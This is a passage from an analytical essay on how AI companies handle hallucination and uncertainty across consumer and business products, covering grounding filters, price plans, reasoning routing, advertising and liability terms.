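In 2024, one of these prompts instructed Claude to end answers about very obscure people, objects or topics, the kind that appear only once or twice on the internet, by reminding the user that it might hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues later identified much the same kind of rare facts as a major source of errors. A developer who used the same model through the API got no such instruction, so any warning had to come from the model's training or the developer's own prompt.

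In this case Anthropic told its consumer product to admit more doubt than its product for developers. This is a single instruction, for models Anthropic has since replaced, and the prompt doesn't show how often they obeyed it. Anthropic probably did this because an app's maker knows a person will read the answer, while a developer may feed it into another program, where an added warning could cause an error.

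### Other companies

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published its own rulebook for AI in September 2026. In a note to users of its consumer Copilot, Microsoft says that a system message guides the product's behaviour. Its sample line tells the model not to provide information that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm. The line instructs the model to refuse, but doesn't tell it what to do when it is unsure.

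In 2025, Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app said that the app should not produce factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. This accuracy standard for a consumer product covers only high-stakes subjects, and a model could meet it by answering correctly, abstaining or refusing. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, so outsiders can check those for instructions about confidence too.

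The most permissive rule came from Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which Reuters reported on in August 2025 and Meta confirmed were genuine. In one example, the standards allowed a chatbot to tell someone that late-stage colon cancer is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals, because no policy required information to be accurate. This is close to the consumer standard that Xing expected, but it isn't evidence that Meta held any business product to a stricter one.

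## The controls over guessing that businesses can buy

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM offer businesses tools that make an AI product less likely to answer. Most of these tools check the model's answer against a set of documents and don't use the model's confidence in that answer. A bank or hospital can therefore run a product that declines to answer more often than a consumer app, even if both use the same model. But some of these tools are off by default, and professional products still made many errors when outsiders tested them.

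### How a filter blocks an answer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out models from many companies through a service called Bedrock. Developers there can add a "contextual grounding check", which AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* illustrates with a bank. The bank's documents list a $10 monthly fee for a checking account, a 1% charge on international transfers and a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments. Suppose a customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card:

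1. The bank's software finds the list of charges and gives it to the model along with the question.
2. The model drafts a reply giving the transaction charge as 23.99%, which is wrong because that figure is for late payments.
3. The check gives the draft one score for grounding (whether the documents support it) and another for relevance (whether it addresses the question). Say the scores are 0.2 and 0.9.
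4. The bank has set both thresholds at 0.7. Because 0.2 is too low, Bedrock withholds the draft and shows a message that the bank wrote in advance, such as "Please call us about this".

Those two scores are invented, but AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* reports a real one. An answer that touched on quantum computing scored 0.01 against a threshold of 0.85 because the source document didn't cover the subject, though the answer may well have been true.

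The bank must set each threshold to a number from 0 to 0.99, because AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists the threshold as a required field. It can also have the check record low scores without blocking anything, but then the customer still gets the wrong charge. The customer can't change any of these settings. When an answer is blocked, the customer sees only the bank's message, which can make the model seem unsure even when it was confident.

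The check can also penalise correct answers. If someone asked what the checking account costs per year, the right answer would be $120, but the documents give only the monthly fee of $10. AWS's default version lowers the score for anything not stated in the documents, including reasonable inferences. A newer version allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing.

These controls are cheap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a price of $0.10 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, counting the documents, question and answer together. Checking a 1,300-character answer to a 200-character question against 8,000 characters of guidelines takes ten units, or a tenth of a cent. If the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day each asked one question a day, checking every answer at that price would cost $40,000 a day, or about $15 million a year. So Xing's argument about computing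 costs is fairly weak for this kind of check, at least on high-stakes questions. A free app would also need to find a trustworthy document for each question, which is probably harder than paying for the check.

### What a score of 0.7 means

A grounding score isn't a probability, so a threshold of 0.75 doesn't mean that at least three in four of the answers shown will be right. AWS warns that its two versions of the check can give the same answer different scores, and tells customers who switch versions to retest their thresholds on their own data.

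Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* defines Google's score more specifically, as a number from 0 to 1 that loosely approximates the fraction of an answer's claims that the supplied documents support. Each sentence counts as one claim. In Google's example, the documents describe the film *Titanic*, and the answer correctly names the director but then says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The answer scores 0.54. Winslet did star in the film, but the sentence gets no credit because Pitt did not.

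An average like this can hide a serious error in a long answer. If nine sentences about a drug are well supported and the tenth gives an invented dose, the overall score would be roughly 0.9, and a hospital that filters only on that score, with a threshold of 0.7, would accept the answer. Developers can ask Google for a separate score for each claim, which would flag the dose as unsupported.

### Checking answers against rules

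AWS also sells a stricter tool, Automated Reasoning checks, for subjects governed by explicit rules. In AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), Danilo Poccia sets up the tool for an assistant that tells people whether they qualify for a mortgage. Poccia uploads the lender's policy, and the software translates it into logical rules about credit scores, down payments and the like. It then translates each of the assistant's answers into the same form and tests it against the rules.

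If the policy requires a credit score of at least 620 and a down payment of at least 10%, "You qualify" is valid for someone with a score of 700 and a 15% down payment, and invalid for someone with a score of 580. For someone who has given only a score of 700, the result is "satisfiable", meaning the answer could be true or false depending on facts the check doesn't have. This is more useful than a general warning because it shows which fact is missing. The consulting firm PwC worked with AWS on a tool for electricity companies that uses invalid and satisfiable results to rewrite the answer.

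AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for these checks. "Up to" describes the best case, and Poccia's post doesn't describe the test behind the number. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) instead claims accuracy "at detecting correct responses". On that wording, the figure doesn't cover wrong answers that the checks approve, which is what a buyer most needs to know about. If a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a check that recognises 99% of the right ones approves 891 of them. The claim would be true whether the check also approved 5 of the wrong answers or 40.

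The guarantee also covers only part of the process. Once the rules and the answer are in logical form, the software can check one against the other exactly, but the translation from ordinary language can go wrong, so AWS lets developers set a confidence threshold for it. If the lender's policy is out of date, the check will still enforce it.

The price is $0.17 per 1,000 text units for each set of rules. In AWS's example, a company checks treatment suggestions for 5,000 patients a month against medical guidelines for $6.80. Writing and testing the rules presumably costs far more.

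### Keeping a model to a company's documents

Filters check an answer after the model has written it. Microsoft also sells settings that control what information the model draws on. Azure OpenAI On Your Data, which Microsoft is now retiring, is a service for building chatbots on a company's files. Its "Limit responses to your data" setting is on by default and tells the model to rely only on those files. If the developer turns it off, the model fills gaps with what it learned in training.

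A second setting in that service, called strictness, runs from 1 to 5, with a default of 3. It controls which passages from the company's files reach the model, not how confident the model must be to answer. At 5, the software passes on only passages that closely match the question. If it removes the passage that contains the answer, the chatbot will say that it can't find the information, even though the files include it.

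The restriction to company files can also fail. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* covers chatbots that answer questions outside the files despite the restriction, and explains that the setting "isn't a hard switch" and only encourages the model to stay within the files.

Customers have had the same trouble with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's current tool for building chatbots. It has a setting that controls whether the bot may use general knowledge. A Microsoft support article describes a customer whose bot kept hallucinating after they switched that setting off. The article suggests that the bot was mixing what it had learned in training with the company's information, and that the setting may not have been working as intended. A hospital that relied on such a setting could believe its tool was quoting the guidelines when it was partly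 guessing.

These products also differ in what they give the user in place of an answer. When a Copilot Studio bot can't answer, it asks the user to rephrase, and after two requests it starts an escalation procedure, according to Microsoft. Google's tool for customer-service bots gives each answer a groundedness score, and the developer can set a minimum from 1 to 5. If an answer falls below the minimum, the bot returns the relevant passages from the source instead, according to Google Cloud's *google.cloud.ces v1.types.DataStoreTool.GroundingConfig*. A doctor who gets three passages from the dosing guidelines is much better off than one who gets only "I don't know", so a hospital could set a higher minimum with this design.

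### A cautious system around an ordinary model

None of the filters described so far changes the model. AWS lets customers apply its checks to models that run elsewhere, including those from OpenAI and Google. Google Cloud says its grounding check works on any text, including text written by a person. The check doesn't require information about how sure the writer was.

Two kinds of product look alike from the outside. One uses a cautious model, which abstains when its confidence is low. The other uses an ordinary model, which may guess readily, but other software blocks some of its guesses.

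The two controls fail in different ways. Suppose a hospital's staff ask 100 questions. The hospital's guidelines have correct answers to 60 of them, outdated answers to 10 and nothing on the other 30. The model follows the guidelines on the 70 questions they cover and answers the other 30 from its training, getting 21 of those right.

| | Right | Wrong | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 81 | 19 | 0 |
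| Perfect grounding filter | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The filter prevents 9 errors but also blocks 21 right answers. By the threshold formula, it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. All 10 outdated answers get through because they match the guidelines. A model that could estimate its own uncertainty could keep some of the 21 right answers, and if its training data included newer guidelines, it might flag some of the outdated ones. A hospital could still reasonably prefer the filter, since staff can trace every answer to a document the hospital approved.

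Microsoft sells a tool that goes further and rewrites the answer. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a check that labels text as grounded or ungrounded in a source and can correct it to match. If a model gives 1065 as the year of the Battle of Hastings and the source gives 1066, the tool changes the answer to 1066. If the dates were swapped, the tool would presumably replace the correct year with the wrong one. When Microsoft introduced the feature in 2024, it cautioned that closer agreement with documents doesn't guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs lists the check at $0.38 per 1,000 text records.

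IBM offers a score that is closer to a measure of the uncertainty in a model's output. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes add-ons for its Granite 4.1 models, each trained for a single task. One checks whether the retrieved documents can answer the question, and another scores certainty. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics* (2025) describes earlier versions of both, in which the certainty score is a percentage. A developer could compare that percentage directly with a confidence threshold, which wouldn't make sense with a grounding score.

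IBM released one of these earlier add-ons as an experiment. According to IBM Research's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, the add-on's certainty scores are calibrated and the model keeps its full abilities with it installed. So the model still answers as readily as before, and the developer has to decide how to use the score. Buyers would also need to check the calibration on their own questions, because the filters that Moon and Terven tested did badly on unfamiliar questions.

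Some businesses are working on the same problem themselves. *Confidence-based response abstinence*, a project published by the bank Capital One, estimates confidence from a model's internal activity as it answers from retrieved documents. The researchers intend it for high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

### What a business gets if it changes nothing

The default matters as much as the range, because busy developers often leave settings alone.

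| Control | What it checks | Choices | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon grounding check | Answer against documents and question | Threshold from 0 to 0.99 | Off; no preset threshold |
| Amazon Automated Reasoning | Answer against logical rules | Confidence threshold for the translation | Off |
| Google grounding check | Share of claims that the documents support | Threshold from 0 to 1 for citing a source | 0.6 |
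| Google answer filter | Answer against documents | None, low or high | None |
| Google customer-service bots | Answer against documents | Minimum score from 1 to 5 | Optional |
| Azure "Limit responses to your data" | Nothing; it instructs the model | On or off | On |
| Azure strictness | Documents against question | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Copilot Studio general knowledge | Nothing; it sets what the model may draw on | On or off | Apparently on |
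| IBM certainty score | The model's confidence | A percentage | Developer must add it |

The answer filter in the fourth row is part of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces. Google Cloud's *GroundingSpec* lists the filter's levels but doesn't give the scores that "low" and "high" stand for, so customers have to test how much each one blocks.

Microsoft's training module *Generative Answers* tells people building a Copilot Studio bot to start by disabling general knowledge if they want it to answer only from supplied information, which implies that the setting is on in a new bot. Microsoft later added a separate switch to Agent Builder that discourages bots from answering from the model's own knowledge. That switch is off by default, according to CloudScout's *New declarative agent control to prioritize agent knowledge sources*, which reposts Microsoft's notice. A business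 that keeps the default settings may therefore get a bot that guesses about as freely as a consumer app.

All of these controls are for people who build products. Someone using a chat app can attach a document and ask the model to answer only from it, much as a developer would in a system prompt. But the user can't set a threshold or tell whether anything enforces the request.

### Tests of professional products

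Companies that sell AI to businesses like to contrast it with error-prone consumer chatbots. Salesforce's *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* calls mistakes in consumer settings "meme-worthy" but treats them as a serious warning in a business. As evidence for its own product, Agentforce, Salesforce cites the tax firm 1-800Accountant, where it resolved 70% of chats during tax season without an appointment, case or call.

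Salesforce's measure counts customers who needed no further help, not correct answers. If Agentforce confidently gave someone the wrong filing deadline and they believed it, the chat would presumably still count as resolved. A bot that abstained and passed the customer to an accountant would lower the figure. The measure therefore rewards guessing for much the same reason that right-or-wrong tests do.

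Independent tests are more informative, and the best known is of legal research tools. Legal research companies had claimed that searching a database of real cases would avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) put just over 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. By that measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database, on about 43%.

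The professional tools were better than the general model but still far from free of hallucinations. These figures are out of date, because the companies have had two years to improve their tools and GPT-4 has long been superseded. The questions were deliberately hard, and some contained false premises, so the rates would have been lower in everyday use.

More than 60% of the responses from a third tool in the study, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, were incomplete, meaning that it declined to answer or gave an answer without proper support. It still hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, the same as Lexis+ AI. Hallucinations therefore made up more than two-fifths of its other responses. A lawyer who took the tool's frequent non-answers as a sign of careful judgement would have trusted those other responses too much.

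In medicine, the antibiotic study by Hambrick and colleagues is a more recent comparison. OpenEvidence, the only product in it made for clinicians, was by far the most accurate but acknowledged uncertainty less often than Claude did. It may have been more accurate because it had better sources or a model better suited to medicine.

Neither study compared a company's business product with the same company's consumer app, so they can't show whether any company holds the two to different standards.

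### Whether businesses use the controls

The cloud companies don't appear to publish how many customers turn these controls on or what settings they choose. Complaints and troubleshooting guides give some idea of what customers want, but they overrepresent people with problems.

Some customers want strict limits on guessing. Chan (2026), who runs the legal software company DocPro, asked Microsoft in June for continued access to a stable model. DocPro's products depend on answers drawn from fixed sets of documents, and Chan worried that newer models, which reason at more length, might be less suited to this. Chan received an automated reply that a forum request couldn't override Microsoft's policy on retiring models. A business that has adjusted its controls may have to start again whenever the model changes.

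Google's customers have faced a similar risk. The forum post *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store* (2025) reports that, from 4 May 2025, the model's responses to one developer stopped including confidence scores for supporting passages. The developer had expected to use those scores to audit answers and filter out weak references. This is one person's report, but it shows how much a business's checks on answers can depend on scores that its supplier provides.

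Other advice is for businesses whose bots decline to answer too often. If a bot reports finding nothing when the information is in its files, Microsoft's troubleshooting guide suggests lowering the strictness. For bots that give too many "I don't know" replies, Microsoft's main guide to the service suggests splitting documents into smaller pieces so that the search can find the right passage. Microsoft also promotes general knowledge in Copilot Studio as a way to help customers when a bot's prepared topics don't cover their question, though it advises checking such answers against other sources.

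This is weak evidence that businesses loosen their controls because customers dislike non-answers. Most of the advice is about questions that the company's files do answer, so a developer who follows it may just be fixing a bad search. But lowering the strictness also lets in less relevant documents, which can distract the model.

When businesses set strict limits, it is often consumers who get the more cautious answers. AWS suggests that a financial company may need a high threshold for an app its customers use. Someone could ask their bank's chatbot about a charge and be told to phone the bank, then ask a free chat app the same question and get a guess.

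## What each price plan gets

AI companies offer different models on different price plans, so two people who never change a setting can get wrong answers at different rates. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began moving ordinary ChatGPT conversations to GPT-6. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users got the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

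| Plan | Buyers | Monthly price | Chat model in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | Individuals | Nothing | GPT-6 Luna |
| Go | Individuals | $8 at its US launch in January 2026 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Plus | Individuals | $20 at its launch in 2023 | GPT-6 Sol |
| Pro | Individuals | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6 Astra for the longest reasoning |
| Business | Organisations | Charged per seat | GPT-6 Sol |
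| Enterprise | Large organisations | Negotiated | GPT-6 Sol, subject to the administrator's settings |

Customers who pay more get a different chat model from those who pay little or nothing, whether they are businesses or consumers. A consumer on Plus gets the same chat model as analysts at a bank. Go subscribers pay every month but get the same model as free users.

OpenAI has since updated both models. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a 29 October change to Luna, probably the one that made free users' answers more concise and less flattering. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers a newer version of Sol.

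### Errors on the free model and the paid one

OpenAI compared earlier versions of Sol and Luna in August 2026, when it introduced new chat versions of GPT-5.6. On prompts about finance, medicine and law, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

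So where the old model gave 100 faulty answers, Luna would give 38 and Sol 32. Free users therefore got about 19% more faulty answers than Plus users on the same prompts, but far fewer than anyone using the old model had in July. The Decoder described the August change as giving free users more chats but a weaker model. Luna is weaker than Sol, but the description is misleading if it is read as a comparison with what free users had before.

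How much the gap matters depends on how often the old model was wrong, which the two percentages don't show. The table uses three possible error rates.

| Faulty answers from the old model | From Luna | From Sol | Extra faulty answers per 1,000 with Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 3 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 6 |
| 30% | 11.4% | 9.6% | 18 |

A model can lower its score on this kind of test by knowing more, writing less or declining to answer. A long reply about a drug has more room for error than a short one, and OpenAI advertised the new Sol as giving "more focused answers" as well as more reliable facts. The percentages also don't separate abstentions from correct answers, or hedged errors from confident ones. If Luna had marked all 38 of its faulty answers as doubtful and Sol had stated its 32 with confidence, free users would have been better warned about errors.

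OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report on the October models, has a section on hallucinations and another on performance in cases users had flagged. Flagged cases are useful because they come from real conversations, but people can only flag errors they notice, so the cases would probably not include a wrong dose that the model stated confidently and the patient believed.

A cheaper model usually knows less, so Luna's extra errors aren't evidence of a double standard of honesty. OpenAI trained the September versions of Sol and Luna with methods similar to those it used for Astra, its most capable GPT-6 model, according to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. That makes it less likely that OpenAI deliberately made Luna less honest, though it could still have tuned Sol and Luna differently for chat.

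If OpenAI held both models to the same standard, free users should hear "I don't know" more often than paying users. Suppose Sol's confidence is at least 75% on 80 out of 100 questions, and Luna's on 70. If both models abstain below 75%, Sol abstains 20 times and Luna 30. If OpenAI then decided that free users wouldn't tolerate that many abstentions and limited Luna to 20, Luna would have to answer 10 questions with confidence below 75%. Equal abstention rates would therefore be a warning sign that OpenAI was holding the free model to a lower standard, as commentators who expect consumer models to bluff have predicted.

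### What the better model costs

In September 2026, OpenAI charged developers 20 times as much for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-6 Luna, which gives a rough idea of why it doesn't give everyone Sol. A million tokens, which are pieces of text usually shorter than a word, cost $2 going into Sol and $10 coming out, compared with $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

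Take a question that comes to 1,000 tokens with the earlier conversation included, and an answer of 500. At those prices, a thousand such exchanges cost $0.35 with Luna and $7 with Sol. If the old model's error rate was 10%, the extra $6.65 prevents six faulty answers, or about $1.10 for each one. At an error rate of 30%, it comes to 37 cents. (This combines the error rates of one generation with the prices of the next, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.)

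Cost is a reasonable argument for using Luna on most free questions, but a poor one for using it on all of them. A dollar is a lot to pay to prevent a mistake about a film's release date, but very little to prevent one about a drug dose. OpenAI could send only free users' medical, legal and financial questions to the better model.

Businesses that build on the API also have to weigh price against accuracy, and many will choose the cheap model. Franzen describes both Luna and Sol as workhorses for common business tasks that need less intelligence. A shop's support bot could therefore run on Luna while the shop's owner uses Sol at home on a Plus plan. The consumer product would then have the more accurate model, and the shop's customers would have no choice about which model the bot uses.

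A single account can also include two versions of the same model. OpenAI tuned the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats and did not use it in ChatGPT Work, its tool for longer tasks such as research and reports, or in Codex, its tool for programmers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the "August" models in chat from the "July" models that stayed in use for work. Plus subscribers could use both. If one version hedged more than the other, the same subscriber would get different standards for different kinds of task.

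### Automatic switching to reasoning models

For nine months, OpenAI gave users on its more expensive plans another advantage that had little to do with which models they could use. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added software to ChatGPT that routed each question to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model. Until then, users had to pick a reasoning model themselves, and few did. Soon after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

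In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users between quick and reasoning models. Somatirtha's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* reports that these users' questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant, a quick model, unless they asked for reasoning. Plus and Pro users kept the automatic switching.

OpenAI presented this as a matter of choice, since anyone who wanted reasoning could still select it. A source familiar with the matter gave WIRED a different reason, which was that the switching had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users. Reasoning models also cost more to run, which matters most when users pay nothing.

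The two accounts can both be true, but choice doesn't explain why OpenAI treated the plans differently. If people prefer to decide themselves when a model should reason, Plus subscribers presumably do too. Cost explains the difference better. The fall in daily use might also explain it, if free users are quicker to leave than people who have already paid for the month.

That reported fall is the closest public evidence for Xing's prediction that a more careful chatbot would lose its users. But it comes from one anonymous source, with no published figure. The users also left a product that answered slowly rather than one that expressed uncertainty, so the fall doesn't show that people dislike being told "I don't know".

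Removing automatic switching between models could have raised free users' error rate a good deal, even though every model stayed the same. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions need careful reasoning, and the quick model gets 30% of those wrong while the reasoning model gets 10% wrong. If the software recognises 70 of the 100 and sends them to the reasoning model, users see 16 errors on hard questions (7 from the reasoning model and 9 from the quick one). Without switching, if users select the reasoning model for only 5, they see about 29. These figures are invented, but it is realistic to assume that users would rarely select the reasoning model. The Decoder notes that people largely ignored the menu for choosing a model, and fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day before switching began, though they had limited access to those models then.

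People who couldn't tell that their question was hard needed the software most. Someone who asks for a cefepime dose may not know that failing kidneys make the question hard, and so won't think to ask for reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't make a model honest, though. It helps with problems a model can work out, such as a dose that depends on weight and kidney function, and much less with arbitrary facts such as a birthday. OpenAI's o4-mini was a reasoning model, yet it rarely abstained on SimpleQA. OpenAI's reasoning models did follow its Model Spec more closely than its quick models did, so the plans may also have differed a little in how closely their models followed OpenAI's honesty rules.

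OpenAI ended this difference between plans on 14 September 2026 by retiring automatic switching for Plus and Pro too. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety purposes. This exception is probably for harmful or sensitive conversations, and OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that it covers questions on which the quick model has low confidence.

### Unlimited chats and the Think button

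In August 2026 OpenAI gave Free and Go users a "Think" button, a simpler way to ask for reasoning on harder questions. It also removed their limit on text chats, apart from safeguards against abuse. Plus and Pro users got a slider that sets how much thought goes into each response.

News reports disagreed about which model free users had at that point. Torres (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Gets Unlimited Free Chats and Smarter GPT-5.6 Sol* that they were moving to Sol. OpenAI's release notes and its announcement of the update both list Luna as the new default for Free and Go, and Sol as the model for Plus and Pro.

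Ending the limit may have improved accuracy as much as the new model did. Earlier that summer, people who reached their limit on GPT-5.5 Instant dropped to a weaker fallback, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which did not appear in the menu of models. Text chats now have no limit, so there is presumably no need for a fallback, and a free user should get the same model for the hundredth question of the day as for the first.

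Unlimited chats also give people more opportunities to be misled. If Luna gives 62% fewer faulty answers than the previous model, a user who asks more than about 2.6 times as many questions will still receive more faulty answers.

OpenAI kept its limits on file uploads, images and other tools for these users. The upload limit matters for honesty because uploading a document is the main way for an ordinary user to get an answer based on a source they trust. A patient on the free plan can ask unlimited questions about a medicine, but can upload its leaflet for the model to check only a limited number of times. However, since July, adults in the United States have been able to connect their health records to ChatGPT on any personal plan, including the free one. OpenAI's tool for connecting bank accounts reached Plus in June and Free and Go in October, so free users waited about three months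 longer for answers based on their own finances.

ChatGPT users can ask for more candour at no charge by saving standing instructions that apply to their chats, such as "tell me when you are guessing". In July OpenAI raised the limit on these instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for Plus, Pro and organisations' plans, but a request this short fits easily within the old limit. The experiments on thresholds suggest that a model may follow it unevenly.

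With GPT-6, OpenAI also addressed the delays that reportedly made automatic switching unpopular. Since October, both Luna and Sol can start answering while they are still thinking or using tools, and add findings as they go. This could make careful reasoning easier to offer on a free plan, but it creates a new risk of misleading people in a hurry, who may leave before a correction arrives. Models that answer this way should therefore sound less sure at the start of an answer than at the end.

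### GPT-5.3 Instant and the administrator's switch

The release of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 looks more like the predicted split between businesses and consumers. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse less often and add fewer caveats. The company turned it on by default for consumers but left it off in Enterprise and Edu, the plan for schools and universities, until an administrator enabled it. An accountant could therefore have seen more caveats at work than at home.

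It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI thought large organisations needed the more cautious model. But OpenAI often makes these customers wait, or lets their administrators decide, when the change has nothing to do with caution:

- In July, ChatGPT Work was off by default for Enterprise and Edu during a two-week preview.
- In August, a change that turns long pasted passages into attachments reached Enterprise and Edu after every other plan.
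- In September, OpenAI left its always-on agents, called dots, off by default for Enterprise.
- Also in September, Enterprise and Edu workspaces needed their owners to enable GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that OpenAI promoted for its coding and computer use.

Nobody needs protection from a pasted passage, but these customers have administrators who want to test a change before it reaches thousands of people. That is probably also the main reason for the delay in March. A bank that has written instructions for one model has good reason to check them on the next, because wording that makes one model abstain can fail on another.

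The inclusion of Edu supports the same conclusion. Universities have an administrator, as banks do, but wrong answers don't generally harm students more than they harm patients who use the free app. A policy based on that harm would have put the patients first.

Even so, a default chosen for administrative reasons can affect how many caveats people see. Some administrators probably never changed the setting, so their staff kept the older model and its caveats for as long as OpenAI offered it. The difference was temporary, because later models replaced GPT-5.3 Instant. Extra caveats also don't necessarily make a model more honest. Administrators may have cared more about refusals than caveats, since a model that refuses less might discuss subjects an employer would prefer it to avoid.

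### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Other companies have given free and paying customers the same default model. In February 2026 Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.6 the default for both free users and Pro subscribers. Subscribers got higher usage limits and could choose the larger Opus models. Google had done much the same in December 2025, when it made Gemini 3 Flash the default for everyone in the Gemini app and sold subscribers higher limits on a stronger model. Customers who keep the default therefore get the same error rate whether they pay or not, and only those who select the stronger model get fewer errors.

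In February 2025, Microsoft gave free users of its consumer Copilot unlimited use of a reasoning mode called Think Deeper. Ten months later, OpenAI stopped automatically switching its own free users to a reasoning model. Microsoft's business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, differs from the consumer one mainly in that it can draw on an organisation's own emails and documents.

All three companies have newer models now and may have changed their plans. Their earlier choices still show that an AI company can limit free users' usage instead of giving them a weaker default.

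### Advertising on the cheaper plans

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads on the Free and Go plans in the United States, and that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise would stay ad-free. This split between plans matches the split between Luna and Sol. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would not carry ads.

Without advertising, every question from a free user costs the company money, which it accepts in the hope that the user will one day subscribe. Advertising can cover that cost. At the API prices above, a hypothetical advertising income of $2 per thousand answers would more than cover Luna's $0.35 but fall well short of Sol's $7. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI a reason to let free users chat as much as they like and to keep them on the cheaper model, and OpenAI did both in 2026.

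Advertising's effect on candour is harder to predict. An advertiser gains when someone keeps chatting and when someone buys. A flat "I don't know" might end the conversation, but "I'm not sure, do you know the brand?" would prolong it, so income from longer chats isn't clearly a reason to bluff. Income from purchases is more worrying. If someone asks whether a supplement helps with sleep and the evidence is weak, a confident yes is more likely to sell it than an honest "probably not much".

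OpenAI has made promises that count against this. It said in January that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it promises in the Model Spec not to optimise responses for revenue. It also says it doesn't use connected medical records, or conversations that draw on them, to target advertisements. The last promise protects privacy more than honesty, and it doesn't cover the many people who ask about their health without connecting any records.

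Subscriptions also give a company a reason to discourage its model from abstaining, because renewals depend on satisfied customers, and people give abstentions low ratings whether or not they have paid. Advertising adds to this incentive. There is no public evidence that advertising has made answers on the Free and Go plans more confident, and simply comparing plans couldn't provide any, because the people who see advertisements also get a different model. OpenAI could test for an effect by giving Luna to two groups of free users, showing advertisements to only one, and comparing how often its answers express doubt about things for sale.

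## Who pays when an answer is wrong

AI companies' contracts pass nearly all of the cost of wrong answers to their customers, whether businesses or consumers. Courts and legislators are more willing to make the AI company pay when an ordinary person gets hurt. So although Xing is right that an error can cost a business a great deal, liability may give an AI company more reason to be careful with consumers.

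The threshold formula shows why it matters who pays. Suppose a wrong dose does $19 of harm on average for every $1 of good that a right dose does, so that the best threshold is 0.95. If the AI company gains the full $1 from a right answer but expects to pay only $1 for a wrong one, its most profitable threshold is 0.5. If it expects to pay 5 cents, it does best by answering whenever its model is more than about 5% confident. (This ignores the damage that errors do to its reputation.)

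### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require people who use ChatGPT as individuals to accept that its output may be wrong and to check it before using or sharing it. They also agree not to use output about a person to make medical, legal or other important decisions about that person. OpenAI probably had employers and lenders in mind, but read literally, the rule fits badly with ChatGPT Health, which the company built for patients. Residents of the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.

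Businesses have much the same duty. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether output is accurate enough for its purpose. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

Customers who buy a specialised product still have to check its answers. OpenAI's *Service Terms* tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its output every time and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* records that OpenAI also added disclaimers for its financial products in September 2026.

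Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) warn that a wrong answer may look accurate because it is detailed. This is good advice, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* go further and require businesses to warn their own users. For example, a clinic that builds an app on Claude must tell its patients not to rely on the app's factual claims without checking them.

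These warnings cover every answer equally, as Claude's did in the antibiotic study, so they don't show a patient which doses to distrust. Many people won't read them. Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six AI services from the position of an EU consumer and notes that people generally don't understand such terms well.

The companies also limit how much a customer can recover. The table applies their published limits to four imaginary customers.

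| | Free user | Individual who has paid $20 a month for a year | Developer who has paid $30 in the past year | Business that has paid $1 million in the past year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $100 | $240 | $30 | $1 million |
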